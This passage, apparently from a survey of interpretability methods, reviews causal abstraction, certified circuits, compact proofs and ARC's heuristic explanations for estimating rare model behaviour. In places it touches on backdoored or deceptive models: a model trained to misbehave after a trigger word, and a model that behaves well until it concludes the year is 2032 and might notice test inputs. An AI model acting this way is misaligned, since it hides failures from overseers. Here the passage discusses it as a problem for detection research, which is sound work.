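Causal abstraction has a further difficulty. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers first transform a layer's activations into new coordinates and look for the variable there. The transformation has to be reversible so that they can change a coordinate and convert the result back into activations. They usually choose a linear transformation, such as a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter and colleagues prove that without some such restriction the test becomes trivial, because under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that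 solves it.

They assume that the set of possible inputs is countable, which holds for text and digital images. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, so that no layer loses information about the input. Every layer must also have activations that lead to each possible output. The network must have enough room to arrange the algorithm's variables in the right order, and it must solve the task.

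These assumptions make the result less surprising. If a layer's activations still determine the input, a complicated enough transformation can recover that input, run the algorithm and write the algorithm's variables into the new coordinates. When a researcher changes one of these variables, the reverse transformation can convert the result into activations that lead to the required output. The perfect match therefore provides almost no information about the network, because the transformation itself runs the algorithm.

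Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible transformations to see whether this happens in practice. For indirect object identification, the transformations reached near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. On the task with two pairs of objects, they exceeded 80% for a small network with random weights. For an algorithm that starts by copying the first object, however, their accuracy stayed near 50%, probably because they still weren't powerful enough. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear transformations came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task.

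If nonlinear transformations are allowed, a researcher can find almost any algorithm she likes in a network. One reply is to allow only linear transformations, and Sutter and colleagues agree that this avoids the problem. But it assumes that networks store their variables linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always, so a researcher who accepts this restriction may miss the algorithm that the network really uses.

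Another reply is that the theorem proves only that a matching transformation exists. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting, and the proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Their experiments weaken this reply, because the team scored the trained transformations on held-out examples. The experiments also suggest a remedy. Simpler transformations were enough for a good match as training went on, so researchers could report how complex a transformation they needed and whether it works equally well on a network with random weights. An earlier debate about *probes*, small models trained to read a variable from activations, produced several controls of this kind but no agreement on which to use.

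### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Some disagreement between explanations is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that people can describe one circuit at several levels of abstraction, so its interpretations can't be unique. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude this kind of disagreement by comparing only explanations with the same goal and the same strategy for simplifying the network. They still found explanations with different algorithms, or with the same algorithm in different places.

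Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. Wu and colleagues made a similar argument after Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a network normally works. Orgad and colleagues also judge an explanation by its use, and they add that practical tests are evidence that a finding reflects the model rather than a quirk of the analysis.

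The pragmatic view is reasonable as long as people use an explanation under conditions similar to those of the test. It is less reassuring for an auditor who wants to know whether a model would behave badly in a situation she hasn't tested. Two explanations can agree on every tested input and intervention but imply different behavior in that situation.

Anyone who needs a single explanation will want stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough, because using one more neuron doesn't make a rival explanation obviously wrong. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation, and that explanatory faithfulness measures how closely a candidate matches it. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they also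 prefer explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small edit improves the balance between accuracy and complexity. It is an open question whether these criteria would leave only one explanation of a large network.

### Certifying a circuit over a whole region

Formal verification can't settle which of two faithful circuits is the right one, but it can establish whether each stays faithful on inputs nobody has tried. Hadad and colleagues start with a few images and define a region that contains every image within a small distance ε of one of them. In their experiments, this means that no pixel value changes by more than ε. A circuit C of a network G is *input-robust* if

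‖f_C(z | rest = α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in the region.

Here f_G(z) is the full network's output, and f_C(z | rest = α) is the circuit's output when everything outside the circuit is fixed at α. The two outputs may differ by at most the tolerance δ.

A verifier normally analyzes one network at a time, but this condition compares two. Hadad and colleagues therefore stack a copy of the circuit with the full network, forming one larger network that gives both the same input and returns both sets of outputs. The verifier then searches the region for an input on which the outputs differ by more than δ. If it proves that none exists, the circuit is certified.

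Input robustness still depends on the patching values α, which are all zero in these experiments. *Patching robustness* removes that choice by holding the input x fixed and varying the patched values:

‖f_C(x | rest = α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α that some input z in the region produces.

To check this, the researchers run the full network on z and the circuit copy on x, feeding the first run's activations from outside the circuit into the second run. The verifier then covers every z in the region.

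The method finds a circuit by removing the network's components one at a time, as it does for sufficient sets. It works back from the last layers and certifies what remains after each removal. The comparison method follows the same procedure but checks faithfulness only on the sampled images. The table gives average results for input robustness.

| Network and task | Components | Sampled circuit: average size | Sampled circuits faithful across the region | Certified circuit: average size | Seconds, sampled / certified |
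|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.23 / 2,971 |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.11 / 991 |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.31 / 612 |
| TaxiNet, aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 / 180 |

All the certified circuits were faithful across the region, as the method guarantees. On CIFAR-10, finding one took nearly 13,000 times as long as finding a sampled circuit. The sampled circuits' failures are striking because the regions were so small. Each circuit had to cover only three images and their close neighbours, and on CIFAR-10 the altered images look almost identical to the originals.

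A failure here means the outputs differed by more than the tolerance, which may not change the model's decision. On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues also tried requiring only that the winning class keep half its lead over the runner-up. Under this criterion, 73% of the sampled circuits passed, compared with 19.2% under the original.

Certified circuits were usually only slightly larger than sampled ones, and the extra components can be informative. In one CIFAR-10 example, the certified circuit for a picture of a bird included a first-layer filter that was missing from the sampled circuit. It was the only first-layer filter in the certified circuit with a strong positive response to the area where most of the perturbation lay. Hadad and colleagues suggest that it may have helped stabilise the output, but they present this as an illustration, not a test.

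For larger regions, the certificates were still correct but explained very little, because the certified circuits included almost the entire network. On MNIST with ε at 0.05, none of the sampled circuits stayed faithful, and the certified ones grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons. On TaxiNet with ε at 0.01, the certified circuits contained an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters.

The results for patching robustness were similar. On CIFAR-10, 46.4% of the circuits found with zero patching and 33.3% of those found with mean patching passed the check, excluding the 31% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time. The certified circuits took about 5,400 seconds each and kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average. The MNIST results were more encouraging, with certified circuits averaging 17 neurons, compared with 20 for those found with zero patching.

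### What counts as a minimal circuit

People generally find smaller circuits easier to interpret, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six components whose outputs it combines by XOR, written ⊕:

v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0

XORing a value with itself gives 0, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the whole network outputs x2. In this example, a circuit is faithful if it also outputs x2 for all four possible inputs.

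| Kind of minimality | Condition on a faithful circuit | Example | What the condition still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | v1 to v6 | v6 does nothing |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 | v2 and v3 can go together |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 | A smaller circuit exists elsewhere |
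| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 | Another circuit of equal size may exist |

Hadad and colleagues use v1 to v5 as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit. But removing any one of those five components breaks the circuit, so it is also locally minimal. Adding v6 would give a circuit that is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal.

The example also shows that certification doesn't remove the problem of multiple explanations. The circuits {v1} and {v2, v4} have no component in common, but a verifier would certify both because each matches the network on every input. The first reads x2 directly, and the second reconstructs it from x1 and x1 ⊕ x2. Preferring the circuit with the fewest components would select {v1} here, but it wouldn't help us choose between the two neurons that both copied the input.

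Stricter forms of minimality generally require more checks. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit using a number of checks that grows logarithmically with the number of components. Repeatedly passing through the network until no component can be removed yields a locally minimal circuit, but the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of components. A single pass is enough for subset-minimality if faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components never breaks a faithful circuit. Faithfulness isn't monotonic in the XOR example, since v1 is faithful alone but not together with v2.

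Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both input and patching robustness makes faithfulness monotonic under two conditions. The patching region must contain the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region must be one that a single input in that region could produce. The second condition is hard to meet because a real image won't usually produce some activations that match one picture and the rest that match another.

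The search for the smallest circuit begins with small groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. If faithfulness is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each group. The size of the smallest set that meets this requirement is a lower bound on the circuit's size, and if that set is itself faithful, it is the smallest possible circuit. The method sometimes succeeded on the MNIST network, but even with groups of at most three components, it needed thousands of verifier queries for a single image.

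### Why certified circuits are still small

Other algorithms face this difficulty too. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (ICLR 2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of the search for circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, a basic type of network, are intractable under standard assumptions in complexity theory. These include searches for the smallest sufficient circuit. Many versions stay hard even when features such as the network's depth or the circuit's size are small, and approximate answers can be hard to find too. More modest goals, such as quasi-minimality, are feasible. These are worst-case results, so a search may still be quick on a particular network.

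A short search can still be slow, because each verifier query is NP-hard and stacking a circuit with its network makes the query larger. Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, and limited most queries to 45 seconds. Verifiers can sometimes check simpler properties of larger networks, but the researchers acknowledge that these tools remain limited for state-of-the-art models. Their MNIST network has 10,479 parameters, while the smallest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues studied has 31 million and still can't learn to identify the indirect object.

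## Using an explanation to shorten a proof

The verifiers in the previous section use only a network's weights, without an explanation of what its parts do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use such an explanation to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of its inputs right, and they judge the explanation by the proof. A good explanation should give a guarantee close to the network's true accuracy, with far less computation than trying every input.

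### What the proof establishes

The theorem always has the same form:

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

M is the network, t is an input and l is its correct label. The function f scores the network's output against the label, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of inputs. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the left side is the network's accuracy and b is a lower bound on it. In principle, f can be any exactly specified measure of performance.

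Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument Q, which people write once. It shows that a computation C, run on the weights of any network with the right architecture, never returns a number above that network's true accuracy. The second is a record of running C on one network, which returns the number b. Gross and colleagues expect any reasonable Q to be much shorter than the list of weights, so they leave Q out when measuring a proof's length and count only the computation in C.

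Two proofs are possible without an explanation of the network. C can return 0, which is a valid lower bound on any network's accuracy but a *vacuous* one, because it rules nothing out. Or C can run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. An explanation is useful if it allows a better compromise between the tightness of the bound and the amount of computation.

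The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong about the network. In that case b is lower than it should be, but Q ensures that b never exceeds the true accuracy. So an AI could supply an explanation that no person can assess, and people could still rely on the resulting bound if they had checked Q and the computation.

### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on a very small *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models. It reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so the researchers could run all of them and compare each bound with the true accuracy. They trained 151 networks from different random seeds, each on fewer than 2.5% of the possible inputs. Their accuracy averaged 0.9992. Each network has about 8,300 weights, based on a count of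 its weight tables.

A transformer processes its input as *tokens*, and here each of the four numbers is one token. The network has one *attention head* and no other layers, and it outputs its answer at the last position. There, the attention head assigns each token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines the tokens' contributions in those proportions. The last token also affects the output through a *direct path* that bypasses attention.

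The researchers found that the network attends more to larger tokens and copies what it attends to. Raising a token by 1 multiplies its attention weight, relative to the others, by about 3.4. If the input contains a 50 and three 40s, almost all the weight goes to the 50. If it contains a 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets only about 53%. Each token mostly raises the score of its own number, so the number with the most weight usually gets the highest score, though by a much smaller margin in the second case. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but one of those is the largest token in only about 0.01% of inputs.

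The order of the tokens hardly matters. Removing the effect of position on attention left average accuracy practically unchanged, at 0.9993. The direct path also contributes very little.

### How each finding removes cases

The *cubic proof* uses the fact that attention combines contributions by weighted averaging. For example, in the input 12, 50, 30, 41, the 12 and the 30 might each raise the score of some wrong answer. Two copies of whichever raises it more would raise it at least as much as one of each. So if the network is right on every simplified input of this kind, such as 12, 50, 12, 41 and 30, 50, 30, 41, it must also be right on the original.

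C then has to check only inputs with at most three different tokens: the largest, the last and one other. The number of cases falls from 64⁴ to on the order of 64³, which gives the proof its name. Since position hardly matters, C can also assume the worst order for each set of tokens instead of trying every order, and this loosens the bound only slightly.

The *sub-cubic proofs* avoid going through every combination of three tokens. A token far below the largest gets so little attention that it hardly matters which one it is, so C can group all such tokens and assume the most harmful contribution any of them could make. If another token is too close to the largest, the researchers count the input as wrong. For the direct path, they similarly use the worst value over all possible last tokens.

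Some of these proofs also simplify the table of attention scores, which has a row for each possible last token and a column for each token it might attend to. The last token has almost no influence on where the network attends, so the 64 rows are nearly identical. A proof can therefore replace the table with a single row and allow for the error. Gross and colleagues combined such choices to produce 100 sub-cubic strategies, or 102 with the cubic and brute-force proofs. The table of bounds gives averages over the 151 networks, with the other figures rounded to powers of two.

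| Proof | Proven accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the regrouping trick described below | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified attention table | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, with a cheaper version of that simplification | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

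The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Going from the cubic to the sub-cubic proof reduces the operations by only another factor of 16 and lowers the bound by 25 points. The networks' accuracy stays the same, but the researchers can prove less of it.

*Unexplained dimensions* are the numbers that someone would still have to read off the network after accepting the proof's description of its structure. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof leaves only the entries of three 64 × 64 tables and two 64 × 4 tables, a total of 12,800 numbers, or roughly 2¹⁴.

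The regrouping trick doubles the sub-cubic bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose one part of the network adds y to the correct answer's lead and another part subtracts y, where y can be 0 or 10. The two always cancel. But if C computes the worst case for each part separately, it uses y = 0 in the first and y = 10 in the second, and finds that the lead could shrink by 10. The trick avoids this error by combining the two terms before C computes the worst case.

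Saving computation matters more on longer inputs. With twenty numbers instead of four, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof gave an average bound of 0.884 in under two minutes.

These theorems still have a gap, because the general arguments are about exact real numbers but computers round their calculations. The researchers think existing methods could bound the rounding error, but leave this to future work.

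### Assuming the worst about whatever is left over

Patching results can depend on the replacement values, but a proof has to hold whatever the unexplained parts of the network do. Gross and colleagues therefore set those parts to the values that would hurt performance most, which they call *pessimal ablation*. This prevents researchers from choosing replacement values that favor their explanation, but the bound on accuracy may be far below the true value.

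The difficulty comes from adding up many small errors. If the signs are random, 10,000 unexplained effects that each change a score by 0.01 will typically change it by a total of around 1. If they all point the same way, the total will be 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it includes a reason why that can't happen.

Gross and colleagues encountered this in the attention scores, which the network computes by multiplying several smaller tables together. Simplifying the finished table of scores causes only a small error. Simplifying the smaller tables first would take less computation, but the proof then has to allow for their errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. To find out how the errors really combine, the researchers would have to multiply the tables in full,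 which is the computation they were trying to avoid.

They call this *compounding structureless error* and consider it a key obstacle to compact proofs. They suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why the noise in one part of a network doesn't build up in the next. To get around this, they suggest that future work estimate how the errors typically combine instead of proving a worst-case bound.

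A more accurate explanation helps. With the same kind of proof, networks whose attention tables were closer to a single repeated row tended to get higher bounds. For one kind of proof, how close the table was to a repeated row accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound.

### Settling a dispute between two explanations

Two teams mentioned in the previous section produced contradictory explanations of the same model. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses compact proofs to investigate that dispute. The network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and learns to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

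Chughtai and colleagues claimed in 2023 that such networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the neurons instead sort rearrangements into blocks, called *cosets*, and respond the same way to every member of a block. Wu and colleagues found that the network learns a small set of vectors, and that each rearrangement shuffles these vectors among themselves. Neurons built this way have both properties that the earlier teams noticed. Each team had described individual neurons correctly but had missed this structure and hadn't explained how the neurons work together.

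To test an explanation, the researchers build an idealised network that follows it exactly. For each pair of inputs, they calculate a lower bound on the right answer's lead in the idealised network, and an upper bound on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also be right. The proven accuracy is the share of pairs that pass this test. Under the new explanation, the idealised network treats all pairs alike, so running it once is enough to find the lead on every pair.

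The researchers trained 100 networks on the task. Using the new explanation, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. They proved nothing about roughly half of the networks this way, and found that many of those didn't have the structure that the explanation describes. For the 55 networks that did have it, the average bound was 91.7%. The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network.

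Interventions had been less informative. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset explanation with experiments that changed the network's activations. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network to which the coset explanation can't apply, and the results still seemed to support it. Passing the experiments was therefore only weak evidence for the explanation, though failing them could have counted against it.

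### How far the method is from language models

The network that finds the largest number has no ReLU layers, which make up a large part of ordinary transformers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied one such layer in a network that adds two numbers a and b modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier work had described what goes into this layer and what comes out, but not how the layer turns one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons approximate an integral:

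∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a+b−c))

The integral runs over φ from −π to π, k is one of a few frequencies the network has learned, and c is a possible answer. The right side is largest when c equals a+b on the clock, so the correct answer gets the highest score. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve, and the layer adds up the rectangles.

The true error of this approximation was between 3% and 5%, depending on the frequency. Without running the layer on every input, the researchers could prove only an upper bound of between 48% and 70%. They count any bound below 100% as informative. The bound is much larger than the true error because some rectangles overlap and others leave spaces, and these errors partly cancel. The researchers don't know an efficient way to calculate by how much. The bound covers only the approximation of the layer, not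 the accuracy of the whole network.

All these proofs depend on people who worked out an explanation by hand for a single task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct a proof automatically from a *crosscoder*, a tool trained to describe the activations in many layers of a network with one shared list of features. The proof goes through the network layer by layer:

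error after layer n ≤ K × (error after layer n−1) + new error at layer n

K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 2 in each of ten layers, an error in the first layer's input could grow about a thousandfold.

The experiments used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The method gave useful bounds for individual ReLU layers but not for the whole model. Much of the difficulty arises when several features act on the same neuron, because analysing them one at a time misses their joint effect. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied on average about 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Penalising the overlap during training raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder reproduced the activations almost as well as before. With a suitable penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved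 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, up from 10%.

The error term was useful even without a complete proof. In a model that researchers had trained to misbehave after a trigger word, the trigger produced unusually strong interactions between features. But *Interactions between crosscoder features* derives the full error term only for ReLU layers, and predicts that better bounds for larger models will require longer proofs.

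Researchers could also change the network to fit its explanation better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a forthcoming paper on this approach by Jaburi, Mehta and colleagues (2025), *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*. The change could reduce the unexplained error that a proof must allow for, but the guarantee would apply to the altered network, not the original. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as a gold standard for evaluating explanations, but say that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

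### Does a shorter proof mean better understanding?

Gross and colleagues argue that it does, other things being equal. Their longer proofs tended to leave more dimensions unexplained. The step they couldn't shorten was copying, and they also couldn't explain how the network copies so efficiently. The failed proofs for the rearrangement networks also support their view, since those failures led researchers to structure that the explanation had missed.

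Ayonrinde and Jaburi also judge compact proofs favourably, after comparing methods against the qualities that philosophers of science look for in a good explanation. They note that compact proofs directly reward accuracy and simplicity. Jaburi co-wrote the paper on rearrangements, so this isn't an independent assessment.

Their own analysis gives a reason to be cautious about simplicity, which they describe as an unsettled notion in interpretability. One can measure simplicity by the number of entities an explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures can rank explanations differently. Compact proofs use another measure, the amount of computation needed to run C. This leaves out Q, although much of the understanding goes into Q, so an argument that took specialists months to find counts as short if the computation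 it justifies is quick.

The evidence that proof length tracks understanding is also rather coarse. The correlation is clear when brute force is compared with the other proofs, but less clear among the sub-cubic proofs. For example, the proof that simplifies the attention table leaves about half as many dimensions unexplained but takes about twice as many operations. Across all the strategies, proofs that use more understanding give worse bounds, although more faithful understanding improves the bound within each kind of proof. Gross and colleagues attribute the worse bounds to compression, since a shorter description of a network usually loses something.

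A proof's length therefore means little unless we also know how tight its bound is. A proof that is both shorter and tighter than another is better, but there is no obvious way to choose between a bound of 0.953 that takes 2²⁵ operations and a bound of 0.702 that takes 2²¹. The choice depends on how much computation someone can do and how strong a guarantee they need.

A poor bound is especially hard to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong or whoever turned it into a proof may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. The regrouping trick, for example, raised the bound from 0.349 to 0.702 on the same networks, using both the fact that some of their parts barely vary and some clever algebra. Wu and colleagues treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but they don't consider their own 0% bound for the coset explanation strong evidence against it.

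A short proof doesn't necessarily teach anyone anything, either. Gross and colleagues could learn small facts from their proofs, such as that the direct path hardly depends on the last token, but they acknowledge gaining no qualitatively new insights. For a superhuman model, a program might find a short proof based on regularities that no person recognises.

A more basic objection is that compounding error could keep a researcher from proving a useful bound even if they understood everything there is to understand about a network. Gross and colleagues take weak bounds as a sign of gaps in understanding, but they also suspect that some of the noise in a network has no structure to find.

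## Explanations written for an algorithm to use

A proof about a network has to allow for noise adding up in the worst possible way, unless someone can prove that it doesn't. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work on compact proofs, has concluded that provable guarantees won't work for large networks. It wants to keep formal explanations but use them to produce estimates, which could be wrong.

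ARC has also given up on explanations that people can understand. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), it argues that networks generally contain mathematical structures far too complex for anyone to understand fully. An explanation could therefore be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. A person or, more likely, a program would write it in a formal language, and an algorithm would use it to estimate the network's behaviour. Most interpretability researchers want people to understand part of a network, whereas ARC wants a complete account that an algorithm can use, even if people understand none of it. If this worked, it would be possible to estimate how often a superhuman model does something dangerous without understanding its strategy.

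Some researchers dispute that networks are mostly unreadable. Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire blames bad tools and a lack of imagination for the difficulty of reading them. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, but he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that interpreting individual neurons can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with an innocent meaning could still contribute to a harmful plan when it fires with others.

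### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the reason for abandoning proof. A proof can ignore the incidental interactions between a network's parts only by establishing that no hidden structure makes them add up, and mathematicians can rarely prove that such structure is absent. For example, nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often in π. Similarly, mathematicians can't prove how some cryptographic hash functions behave when they scramble their inputs.

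But mathematicians can still make a good guess by treating the digits of π as random, in which case a tenth of them should be 0. ARC wants to allow this kind of reasoning about networks. A *heuristic explanation* gives a best estimate by assuming that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. It is *defeasible*, meaning that the estimate can change when someone points out more structure.

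The standard assumption of this kind is the *presumption of independence*, which treats two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection. Near one million, for instance, about one number in 14 is prime. If n and n+2 are prime independently of each other, both should be prime for about one n in 190. The same argument gives the same estimate for n and n+1, but that estimate is wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Taking this into account reduces the estimate for n and n+1 to zero and raises the estimate for n and n+2, which are either both odd or both even.

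People who study circuits already reason this way. In an image classifier, they may find that a neuron that detects curves feeds into a later curve detector, and conclude that the first drives the second. They are assuming that no other neuron cancels the signal. A proof would have to rule out such a neuron, but in a heuristic explanation they can presume there isn't one until somebody finds it.

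ARC's Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did. But unlike a valid lower bound, an estimate can be too high. ARC hopes to reach reliable conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure, but can't be certain the search has found everything that matters.

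### Measuring an explanation in bits

With compact proofs, there was no obvious way to weigh a shorter proof against a tighter bound. ARC's *surprise accounting* measures the corresponding qualities of a heuristic explanation in the same unit, the bit. The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads carries 1 bit of surprise and ten heads in a row carry 10. The total for an explanation is:

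total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on, or equivalently the free choices in it. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour remains given only the explanation. A good explanation has a low total, so adding detail is worthwhile only if it removes more surprise than it adds.

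ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its eight yes-or-no inputs feed into both a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the results. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
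| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a coin flip, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits of surprise. Stating that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could equally have been an AND. An OR of two random values is TRUE three quarters of the time, which lowers the surprise of each TRUE to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

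The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. Each of the 15 pairs adds 1 bit because it could have gone either way. The pattern makes the two halves tend to have opposite values. If the AND and OR gates are random, this tendency halves at each layer, from a correlation of −1 at the start to −0.125 at the final gate. An OR gives FALSE only when both its inputs are FALSE, so the negative correlation raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. The explanation adds 15 bits and removes 15.08, a net reduction of only 0.08 bits.

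But it makes a much better one possible. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Noting this adds 7 bits for the seven pairs of gates. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, the swap makes the bottom half the exact negation of the top, so the final gate computes "A or not A", which is always TRUE. Nothing remains to explain, and the total is 23 bits.

Only the final explanation is a proof. Noticing the OR gate gives an estimate of just 75% for a circuit that is always TRUE, yet it removes more than half of the total surprise. Surprise accounting can therefore give credit for a partial explanation that isn't a proof. It also allows for networks that have memorised facts, because a table of the facts is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

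ARC decides when to stop looking for patterns by comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. It built this circuit by choosing the top half at random and then copying and negating it, so any further pattern should be accidental. A trained network is harder to judge. The circuit's random choices, such as whether a gate is an AND or an OR, are easy to list, but nobody has a comparable list for the billions of weights in a language model.

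### Matching random sampling

More recently, ARC has concentrated on a simpler test of whether an algorithm can estimate a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does for the same amount of computation. Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results, which works well for common behaviour but poorly for rare failures. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates in its inputs, but an intelligent model might notice other details that didn't fit. A failure that almost never happens in testing could become common once the model is in use.

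ARC has a simple example of how structure could help. Suppose a program labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless, and its internals show that it labels an output catastrophic only when three conditions all hold. Suppose also that the model's structure shows that these conditions are independent, and that each has a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take around a million, or 3 million in total.

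The estimate would be rough, since a million samples would contain only about one case of each condition. It also assumes that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability of a catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

ARC's general conjecture is the *matching sampling principle*. It says that every network architecture has an estimator G, and that for any weights θ there is an explanation π that allows G to do at least as well as sampling. The explanation can't be longer than a fixed multiple of the number of weights. M is the network with those weights, and its input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x. For every error tolerance ε, G has to meet two numerical conditions:

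time for G ≤ constant × (time for one run of M) / ε²

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))]

E_c and E_x are averages over random values of c and x, and Var_x measures how much the output varies with x. The limits on G's time and error both come from sampling. Averaging 1/ε² runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance, so a tolerance of ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs. G is allowed about as much time as those runs take, and its average squared error must be no larger than theirs. The third condition is that G must be *mechanistic*.

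ARC believes this because it thinks a pattern too strong to be chance must have a cause in the network's structure. Suppose a circuit has 100 yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 for 49% of their combinations, while a simple heuristic argument predicts 50%. Sampling would detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because several gates share inputs, π can include this fact. But suppose only the first ten inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations, with no deeper reason. Then π can list those ten inputs, and G can try all the combinations in its allotted time.

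If G has time for only 512 of them, it can assume that half of the others give 1, but its error will be only slightly smaller than sampling's. ARC therefore doesn't expect to beat sampling by much in every case. It expects larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

### What makes an estimate mechanistic

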